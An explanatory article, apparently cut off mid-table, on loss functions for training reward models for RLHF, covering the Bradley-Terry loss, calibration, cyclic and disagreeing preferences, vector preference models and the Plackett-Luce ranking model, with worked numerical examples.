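# Loss functions for training preference models: cross-entropy, ranking, margin, contrastive and triplet objectives

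## Preference pairs, scores and the job of the loss

A preference model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which is meant to be higher the more judges prefer the response. Many authors call it a reward model. Language model developers build one when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but people can tell which of two answers they prefer. The model learns from these comparisons. A loss function turns its scores on each comparison into a penalty, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

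The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model.

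### What a preference dataset holds

Each record in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how these records are usually made. Human labelers compare two responses to a prompt and mark a win, a loss or a tie, or they mark on a graded scale how much better one response is. Some projects instead ask for a ranking of four or more responses. Developers then convert these judgments into chosen-rejected pairs, usually losing the distinction between "slightly better" and "far better". *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also counts checks against a known right answer and the verdicts of language models as sources of preference data.

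To train OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses per prompt, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts.

The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Such disagreement limits the accuracy of any preference model, because the same pair can have opposite labels. The InstructGPT reward models matched 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. For the same reason, Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on older public test sets between 60% and 70%.

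### From text to a score

A language model processes text in small units called tokens and computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for each one. Its last layer normally turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. To make a preference model, developers replace this layer with a scalar head, a linear layer with a single output. The model reads the prompt x and the response y together, and the head computes the score r(x, y) as a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's hidden state. Ouyang and colleagues built their preference model this way from a version of GPT-3 that they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations. They used 6 billion parameters because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

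The model scores each response separately, and only the loss combines the two scores. Some methods omit the scoring head and compute an implied score from a language model's probabilities.

A trained preference model's scores have two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates a response, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the language model drifted from its starting point, to limit how far training could exploit errors in the preference model. In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score, without retraining the language model.

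The scale of the scores matters in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-n selection. Doubling every score doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, but it doesn't change which response best-of-n picks.

### Score gap, ranking error and calibration

The score gap of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one:

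Δ = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

For example, a model might score four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, at 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. The human ranking, best first, is A, C, B, D, which gives six pairs.

| Chosen | Rejected | Score gap | Model's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | right |
| A | B | 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 | right |
| A | D | 2.0 − (−0.5) = 2.5 | right |
| C | B | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | wrong |
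| C | D | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 | right |
| B | D | 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5 | right |

Adding 10 to all four scores would change none of the gaps between them, so a loss that depends only on gaps doesn't determine the zero point of the scale. Ouyang and colleagues set it afterwards by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

Ranking error is the share of pairs in which the rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one. Here it is one in six, about 17%. Most papers report accuracy, which is one minus the ranking error, or about 83% here.

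Calibration concerns the size of the gap as well as its sign. It requires a way to turn a gap into a probability, and the usual one is the logistic function:

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1.0 gives 73%, a gap of 2.5 gives 92%, and the gap of −0.5 between C and B gives 38%. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that preferences follow this curve. A preference model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among pairs where it gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, judges should prefer that response 73% of the time.

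*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) plots preference models' accuracy against the score difference and compares the results with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning that they ranked pairs correctly somewhat more often than their score differences implied.

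The opposite fault is overconfidence, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a way to reduce it without changing the model. The method, histogram binning, sorts pairs into bins by predicted probability, then replaces each prediction with the share of pairs in its bin for which judges preferred the first response. On two datasets, this brought the predicted probabilities closer to the observed ones.

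A model can rank two responses correctly without being calibrated. Suppose 70% of judges prefer one response to another. Two judges chosen at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so the pair is more contested than the InstructGPT average. Any score gap in favour of the majority's choice, whether 0.01 or 10, gives a ranking error of 30%, the lowest possible. But the model is calibrated only if the logistic function of the gap equals 0.7, which requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

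### Why ranking error needs a substitute

Gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn, is an obstacle to training on ranking error itself. At each step it calculates how the penalty would change if each parameter moved by a tiny amount, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the penalty.

In the four-response example, raising C's score from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the ranking error at one in six, because C is still below B. Once C passes 1.0, the error jumps to zero. The slope is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at it, so gradient descent has no direction to move in. Burges, Ragno and Le described this problem for web search in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, where the usual quality measures also depend only on sorted order. They distinguish the target cost, which developers care about, from the optimization cost, which developers can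 minimize.

For pairs, the loss nearly always has the same shape. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, write it as a function Φ(Δ) of the score gap Δ that never increases as the gap grows, is continuous at zero and is never smaller than the zero-one error, which is 1 for a misranked pair and 0 otherwise. The average loss is therefore at least as large as the ranking error rate, so pushing the loss towards zero also pushes the error rate towards zero. RankBoost, for example, uses the exponential loss e^(−Δ).

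That guarantee is weak when judges disagree. On the 70% pair, no gap brings the average exponential loss below about 0.92, so the tightest bound the loss can give on the ranking error is 92%, while the actual error is 30%.

Theory gives only limited assurance that minimizing a substitute loss also minimizes ranking error. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) proves that minimizing convex substitutes (bowl-shaped curves, which are easy to minimize) does not in general lead to the lowest pairwise ranking loss, even with unlimited data, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. It also finds that tractable losses can reach the lowest ranking loss if complete preference data are available. Mao and colleagues add that, for many common families of models, getting close to the substitute's minimum gives no useful bound on how far the model is from the lowest ranking error, unless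 the model may abstain on pairs of very similar inputs.

Even a loss that tracks pairwise error perfectly can be the wrong target for best-of-n selection. Burges and colleagues consider a search with two relevant documents, one ranked first and the other last. With ten documents in all, eight pairs are in the wrong order. Moving the relevant documents to second and third place reduces that to two pairs, but puts an irrelevant document first.

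### The slope is the strength of the push

Write the loss on one pair as ℓ(Δ). For any parameter w of the model, the chain rule gives

dℓ/dw = ℓ′(Δ) × (∂r(x, chosen)/∂w − ∂r(x, rejected)/∂w)

The bracket depends only on the network and measures how much a small change in w would widen the gap. The loss function contributes only ℓ′(Δ), its slope at the current gap. The pair has more effect on training when this slope is steeper, and none when it is zero.

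In *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, Burges (2010) derives this factorization for RankNet, a pairwise method for web search, and compares the slopes to forces. Each pair pushes its chosen item up and its rejected item down with equal force. An item in several pairs receives the sum of the forces from those pairs.

With the exponential loss, the push on each pair is easy to calculate because the size of the slope is also e^(−Δ). In the four-response example, the misranked pair (C, B) receives a push of 1.65. The two pairs with a gap of 1.0 receive 0.37 each, the two with a gap of 1.5 receive 0.22 each, and (A, D), with a gap of 2.5, receives 0.08. More than half of the total push goes to the one pair in the wrong order. The net push on each response is 1.79 upwards for C, 1.79 downwards for B, 0.67 upwards for A and 0.67 downwards for D. The scores will not move in exactly these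 proportions, because all four come from the same parameters and a change that raises C may also shift the others.

On the 70% pair the pushes work against each other. Seven judgments in ten widen the gap and three narrow it, and training comes to rest where the two sides balance:

0.7 × |ℓ′(Δ)| = 0.3 × |ℓ′(−Δ)|

The expected exponential loss is lowest at a gap of ½ ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.42, which is half the calibrated value. Applying the logistic function to that gap gives the share of judges who prefer the response as 60% instead of 70%. The responses are still ranked correctly, and the error in the probability comes entirely from the shape of the loss.

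### Loose names

Papers use the names of losses inconsistently, so it is safer to check the formula. In papers on reward models, "ranking loss" often means the Bradley-Terry loss, a smooth penalty on a single pair. In learning theory, a similar phrase can mean the error count, as with the "pairwise misranking loss" of Mao and colleagues.

Lambert uses "contrastive" for any loss that comes from comparing two or more examples, including every pairwise loss. Elsewhere, the term has a narrower meaning, a loss that trains a model to pick out one positive example from among a set of negatives.

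"Margin" is the most confusing term. Lambert uses it both for the observed difference between two scores, which a developer can watch grow during training, and for a number that Meta included in the loss for its Llama 2 models to require a larger difference. Burges says RankNet has a margin because its loss still pushes apart two items with equal scores. Calling the observed difference the "score gap" and the required difference the "target margin" avoids the confusion.

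### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench measures how often a preference model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, on verified pairs from chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Guessing gives 50%. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains and measures how often the model scores the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25%. It separately scores a small "Ties" set of questions that have several correct answers.

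Models score about 20 points lower on the second benchmark than on the first. Both were still in use in mid-2026, for instance in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Outside the Ties set, both benchmarks test only how a model ranks answers, so a loss that improved calibration without changing any ranking would not raise a model's results there. On Ties, Malik and colleagues also check whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

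A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark does not always produce a better language model after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores closely track best-of-n results. However, they warn against simply choosing the top-scoring reward model for reinforcement learning, because results can drop sharply when the reward model and the language model being trained come from different model families.

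## Cross-entropy on pairs: the Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a preference model assigns to a judge's choice. It is the usual loss for preference models with a scoring head. Other names for it are pairwise cross-entropy and pairwise logistic loss.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the Bradley-Terry loss to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without giving them the reward function for their task. Ouyang and colleagues later used the same loss for InstructGPT, applying it to whole responses instead of video clips.

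### Comparing clips of robots and games

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors marked one clip as better, marked both as equally good, or said that they could not compare them. The researchers discarded the pairs that contractors could not compare and turned each remaining answer into target probabilities μ₁ and μ₂ for the two clips. A clear choice gave the better clip 1 and the other 0, and a tie gave each clip 0.5.

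A neural network predicted a reward for every time step, and the sum over a clip was the clip's score, R. The predicted probability that a judge prefers clip 1 was

P₁ = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

and the loss on the pair was

−μ₁ ln P₁ − μ₂ ln P₂

The loss is the cross-entropy between the judge's answer and the prediction. When the judge makes a clear choice, it reduces to the negative logarithm of the chosen clip's predicted probability. The researchers compared their scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings also estimates the chance that one beats the other.

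The researchers made one change to the formula because people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other. They assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability becomes 0.9P₁ + 0.05, which always lies between 5% and 95%. A wrong label can then add at most −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss, whereas the unmodified loss has no upper limit.

With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

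They tested whether comparisons were better training data than scores. In one variant, they trained the network with a squared-error loss to predict a clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where they had already reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

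### Deriving the loss

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item with twice the strength of its opponent wins two times in three. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so Lambert writes the strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(rᵢ) gives

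P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

which is the logistic function of the score gap.

Maximum likelihood then supplies the loss. If the judgments are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(Δ) over all pairs. The best scores make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The loss on one pair is therefore

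ℓ(Δ) = −ln σ(Δ) = ln(1 + e^(−Δ))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. RankNet applied the same loss to pairs of search results in 2005, before it was used for language models.

The slope of the loss gives the strength of the push on each pair:

ℓ′(Δ) = −e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = −(1 − σ(Δ))

The push equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. A confident correct prediction has almost no effect on training, and a confident wrong one has an effect close to 1. In the four-response example, the values are:

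| Chosen, rejected | Score gap | Predicted probability | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B | −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| A, B | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| C, D | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A, C | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| B, D | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| A, D | 2.5 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The misranked pair receives 39% of the total push, compared with 57% under the exponential loss. The difference is much larger for worse errors. At a gap of −5, the push is 0.99 under the Bradley-Terry loss but 148 under the exponential loss, where a single mislabelled pair can outweigh hundreds of good ones. The 10% allowance reduces the Bradley-Terry push to 0.11, because the formula now treats the label as probably wrong. On the pair (C, B), where the model is only slightly wrong, the allowance reduces the push only from 0.62 to 0.54.

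On the pair where 70% of judges prefer one response, the average loss is

−0.7 ln σ(Δ) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(Δ))

Its slope is σ(Δ) − 0.7, which is zero when the predicted probability is exactly 70%. The gap is then ln(7/3), or about 0.85. This is the calibrated value, and it is twice the gap under the exponential loss. The average loss at this point is 0.61, and no scores can lower it further because the judges disagree. With the 10% allowance, the gap is 0.96 because the formula counts part of the disagreement as careless answers.

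### Scoring responses that nobody has compared

The Bradley-Terry model suits a tournament in which each player has many matches, but reward models learn from much sparser comparisons, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Chatbot Arena, a project that ranks language models by people's votes, had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N random comparisons.

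Training works anyway because the network computes the score from the text, so learning from one pair also changes the scores of similar responses, including ones no judge has seen. Statisticians had used the same idea to predict the strength of new sports teams from features such as their line-up. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true score varies smoothly with the network's input, the predicted score gaps converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate.

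The guarantee is weaker for pairs where one response is almost always preferred. Raising the predicted probability from 50% to 51% takes a change of 0.04 in the score gap, but raising it from 98% to 99% takes 0.70. A small error in an estimated probability near 100% therefore causes a large error in the gap, so comparisons between responses of similar quality give more information about the scale of the scores.

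### Gumbel noise and Gaussian noise

The logistic curve also follows from an assumption about how judges make mistakes. Suppose each response has a true score r, which each judge misperceives by a random amount ε. The judge prefers response 1 when r₁ + ε₁ > r₂ + ε₂.

Sun and colleagues show that this gives the Bradley-Terry model if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random values. Its cumulative distribution function, the probability of an error below t, is exp(−e^(−t)). For a given ε₁, response 1 wins if ε₂ is below ε₁ + Δ. Averaging that probability over all values of ε₁, with the substitution u = e^(−ε₁), gives

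P(1 beats 2) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−u(1 + e^(−Δ))) du = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a model with Gaussian errors in 1927. The difference between two Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, so with a standard deviation of 1 for that difference, the probability is Φ(Δ), the cumulative normal distribution. This probit form gives a gap of 0.52 for the 70% pair. The logistic gap of 0.85 is on a different scale because the logistic noise has a standard deviation of 1.81. On that scale, the probit gap would be 0.95.

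The logistic and Gaussian curves are close in the middle and differ in the tails. The Gaussian model gives a large upset almost no probability, so the magnitude of its loss gradient on a badly misranked pair keeps growing with the error. It is 5.2 at a gap of −5, whereas the Bradley-Terry gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude. In chess ratings, the logistic form prevailed because it fitted results better and was easier to calculate with.

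The link function is the curve that converts a gap between scores into a probability. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that a wrong link can bias the inferred scores and the language model trained on them. He instead estimates the curve from the data along with the scores. One version allows any curve that never decreases. The scale of the scores then loses its meaning, because a steeper curve has the same effect as larger gaps. His experiments are small demonstrations that train a language model directly instead of a separate preference model.

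### Scores without a zero and without a limit

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. This constant can differ between prompts, which makes comparing scores across prompts unreliable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that this also makes it hard to set a threshold above which a response counts as good.

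Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which compares responses to one prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such shifts caused problems when they combined several reward models to make errors harder to exploit. Suppose two of three models prefer response B to response A, but the third prefers A and happens to score every response to that prompt 10 points lower. The minimum of the three scores is then the third model's score for both responses, so A wins.

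Their remedy is a centering term, which they add to the loss:

η × (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²

Here η is a small positive number. If the prompt has only one pair, the term pulls the average of the two scores to zero without changing the gap. The responses in the 70% pair would score +0.42 and −0.42. With three or more responses to a prompt, all the sums can be zero only if every score is zero, so the term also shrinks the gaps a little, which is a reason to keep η small. Christiano and colleagues had dealt with the same freedom after training, by rescaling the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed standard deviation.

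Centering doesn't stop the gaps from growing. The loss ln(1 + e^(−Δ)) falls as the gap Δ increases but never reaches zero. If a model ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by ten always lowers the loss further. Statisticians call such data separable. Preference datasets are closer to separable than the disagreement among judges suggests, because most pairs have only one label. If a single judge labels the 70% pair, the data show a unanimous preference, and a network large enough to memorize its training pairs will keep widening the gap.

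Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, note that the loss may then have no minimum. They add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, which guarantees exactly one minimum. With λ = 0.1, a pair with a unanimous label settles at a gap of 2.1, which gives a predicted probability of 89%. The penalty also shrinks gaps that were already finite. On the 70% pair, with all judges' votes counted, the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.69 and the predicted probability from 70% to 67%. Christiano and colleagues instead penalized the network's weights, and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

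### Pointwise cross-entropy and the case for order alone

A simpler loss drops the difference altogether. Pointwise cross-entropy labels every chosen response "good" and every rejected response "bad", then trains an ordinary classifier on single responses:

−ln σ(r(x, chosen)) − ln(1 − σ(r(x, rejected)))

Each score now has a zero point, where "good" and "bad" are equally likely. The score also changes meaning, becoming the log-odds that a response wins a comparison against the responses it was paired with in the dataset. In the four-response example, C beats B and D but loses to A, so its score tends to ln 2, about 0.69. B wins one comparison in three, so its score tends to −0.69, which correctly ranks it below C. But if the dataset had compared C only with A, and B only with D, C would have lost every comparison and B would have won every one, so the classifier would wrongly rank B above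 C.

On the 70% pair, one response is "good" in 70% of judgments and the other in 30%, so their scores are +0.85 and −0.85. The gap is 1.69, twice the calibrated value, and applying the logistic function to it would give a preference of 84% instead of 70%.

Sun and colleagues argue that such an error often doesn't matter. They require only order consistency, meaning that the model gives the higher score to whichever response is truly better. Any increasing transformation of the true score meets this requirement, and best-of-n selection picks the same response under all of them. On this view, the Bradley-Terry loss solves a harder problem than necessary, because it penalizes errors in the probabilities as well as in the order.

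They first assume only that judges choose correctly at least half the time, and more often as the true difference between the responses grows, as in both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. They then show that a model that agrees closely enough with such judges will also agree with the true order on most pairs. Finally, they note that a classifier that labels both responses in a pair correctly has also ordered them correctly, so the error rate on pairs is at most the sum of the error rates on chosen and rejected responses. A developer can therefore use any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees, which are awkward to train on score differences.

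The second step is the weakest for human data. The theorem requires the model to match more than 85% of the judges' choices, and InstructGPT's reward models matched about 72%. In simulations, the Bradley-Terry loss did better than pointwise cross-entropy when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but worse when labels were noisier.

The size of the gaps between scores also matters in reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose three responses are equally likely at the start and the penalty has a weight of 1. If their scores are 0, 1 and 2, the best policy gives the top response 67% of the time. If the scores are 0, 1 and 10, it does so more than 99.9% of the time, although the order is the same. Kallus shows that when the amount of permitted drift is fixed, the best policy stays the same after adding a constant to every score for a prompt or multiplying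 all scores by the same positive number. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others generally changes the best policy.

Sun and colleagues also question the custom of comparing only responses to the same prompt, which neither loss requires. Two answers to one question from the same language model are often similar in quality, which makes judges more likely to err. Pairs drawn from different prompts differ more on average. In simulations with 40,000 labelled pairs, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs selected better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs, especially when answers to the same prompt were very similar. Cross-prompt comparisons would also fix the zero points of different prompts relative to one another, which same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined. However, the judges in these simulations were existing reward models, which can score any answer to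 any question. People may find it much harder to compare answers to different questions, such as a good poem and a good tax explanation.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Giving each response a single score implies that preferences are transitive. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that if A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. The Bradley-Terry model also determines how often A beats C. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the two score gaps of about 0.85 add up to about 1.69, so the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. A dataset with several judgments per pair can test this prediction.

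Suppose three new responses violate transitivity completely: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. With equal scores, the model predicts that each response wins half of its comparisons, and each does, winning 60% against one opponent and 40% against the other. The gradients on each score therefore cancel, and because the loss is convex, equal scores minimize it.

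The model then predicts 50% for every pair, at a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A model free to predict 60% for each of the three pairs would reach

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

The difference is only 0.02, which a developer could easily overlook on a training curve, yet the fitted scores are the same as if judges had tossed a coin on every pair. Unequal scores don't solve the problem, because any strict order agrees with two of the three majorities and contradicts the third. It therefore matches 53% of judgments instead of 60%.

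A cycle can appear even when every judge is consistent. If a third of judges rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

### Averaging over judges who disagree

A 70% preference for one response over another can arise in at least two ways. Every judge may be unsure and choose the first response 70% of the time, or 70% of judges may always choose it and 30% never. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives the same score gap, 0.85, in both cases. The loss also doesn't account for how much the outcome matters to each group. If the majority values the first response 1 point more and the minority values the second 10 points more, the first still gets the higher score, even though the second has the higher average value by 2.3 points.

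Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judgment but is missing from the model's input. They illustrate it with an imaginary college admissions assistant. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

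Their main theorem shows that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that uses each response's average probability of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, the penalty on squared scores, and a model that can give each response any score. Pointwise cross-entropy gives the same order under these conditions, because its scores are log-odds of the same averages.

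Borda count can rank one response above another that most judges prefer. Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B and C 60% of the time each, for an average win rate of 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%. Even without the penalty, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss scores B 0.31 higher than A and predicts that 58% of judges prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. Without C in the dataset, A would rank first.

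Judges who understand this rule can exploit it. If the 60% falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40%, and A moves to the top. Siththaranjan and colleagues use voting theory to derive the general result that judges may have an incentive to misreport.

They also show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average value to judges, but Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips much more consistently than they rate them. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, raises the related concern that a learner without information about how its judges are irrational may infer their preferences poorly.

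Another way to handle disagreement is distributional preference learning, in which the model outputs a probability distribution over scores for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to distinguish them. The model's uncertainty showed where the two goals conflicted. Penalizing responses with uncertain scores made the model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

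*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a version with a fixed rating scale. The model gives each response a probability for every rating, and training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. The predicted distribution can have two peaks when judges fall into two camps. The paper's models, with up to 72 billion parameters, had the best average over four benchmarks, but a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion parameters came first on one of them, scoring 68.3% against 65.3% for the best of the new models. The starting models also differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the loss.

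### General preference models

Even a distribution of scores for each response cannot represent every possible set of pairwise probabilities, so cycles need a different remedy. One option is a pair model, which reads both responses together and predicts which one will be preferred. It can represent any cycle, but ranking K responses takes up to K(K−1)/2 readings, or 120 for 16 responses, while a model that gives each response a single score needs 16. The pair model's prediction also depends on which response comes first in the input, and shuffling the order during training only partly corrects this.

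Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid the repeated readings by giving each response a short list of numbers, a vector, instead of a single score. In the simplest case the vector has two numbers, v = (a, b), and the quantity that replaces the score gap is

s(1, 2) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the two predicted probabilities always add up to one. If b is the same constant for every response, s is proportional to a₁ − a₂, which gives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. If b can vary, the model can represent cycles. If the three responses in the 60% cycle lie at equal distances around a circle, each beats the next by the same amount. With a radius of 0.68, s is 0.405 for each winning pair, the logistic function gives 60%, and the loss falls to 0.673.

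Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial cycles, such as one in which the more honest response beats the more truthful one, the more truthful beats the more helpful, and the more helpful beats the more honest. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50% and 63%. The test shows that the vector model can represent cycles, but not that human preferences contain many of them.

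On RewardBench, the vector model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter language model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Each RewardBench pair has a verified better answer, so the ability to represent cycles is unlikely to explain the gain. The extra numbers in the vector may give the model more room to represent different kinds of quality.

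The benefit for language models trained on its output is less clear. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a stronger model compares answers with those of a reference model, language models trained with the vector model had higher win rates than those trained with a Bradley-Terry model in all twelve comparisons. They also gave longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, the Bradley-Terry versions had higher win rates in ten of the twelve.

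Without a single score for each response, best-of-n selection has no number to sort by, and reinforcement learning has no reward to maximize until the developer chooses what to compare each response against. Zhang and colleagues average s over other sampled responses to the same prompt, so a response's reward depends on what else the language model generated. In the 60% cycle, s is 0.405 for each response against one of the other two and −0.405 against the other, so all three average zero, the same tie that the Bradley-Terry loss produces.

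## Rankings of several responses

Ranking several responses to a prompt gives more information than comparing two, and the judge still reads the prompt only once. The two main ways to turn a ranking into a loss are to split it into pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each, or to use the Plackett-Luce model, which assigns a probability to the whole ranking. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes both and notes that rankings are more informative but require more from annotators.

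### InstructGPT's all-pairs loss

Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses per prompt to collect comparisons faster. When they shuffled the resulting pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled data trains on the same text up to eight times. The pairs from one ranking are also strongly correlated.

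The researchers solved this by keeping all the pairs from a ranking together and treating them as one training example. For a prompt with K responses, the loss is

−(2 / (K(K−1))) × Σ ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

where the sum runs over all K(K−1)/2 pairs. The model no longer overfitted in one pass, and its accuracy and loss on held-out data improved greatly. Training was also cheaper, because the model scored each response once and reused the score in every pair. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons. The labeling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but the researchers dropped tied pairs from training.

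Dividing each ranking's summed loss by its number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Without the division, a ranking of nine responses, with 36 pairs, would count six times as much as a ranking of four, with 6 pairs. But with it, each pair in the longer ranking counts only a sixth as much as a pair in the shorter one, even though the labeler did more work.

In the four-response example, the human order is A, C, B, D and the scores are 2.0 for A, 0.5 for C, 1.0 for B and −0.5 for D. The six Bradley-Terry terms add up to 2.08, and the InstructGPT loss is their mean, 0.347.

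### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those remaining, and so on until one is left. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score:

P(pick i) = e^(rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ)

where the sum covers the responses still available. This function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one, is called the softmax. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of the choices, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that product. As *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes, adding a constant to every score changes nothing, as with the Bradley-Terry model.

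For the human order in the example, the steps are:

| Choice | Available responses | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, C, B, D | 7.39 / 12.36 = 60% | 0.515 |
| C | C, B, D | 1.65 / 4.97 = 33% | 1.104 |
| B | B, D | 2.72 / 3.32 = 82% | 0.201 |

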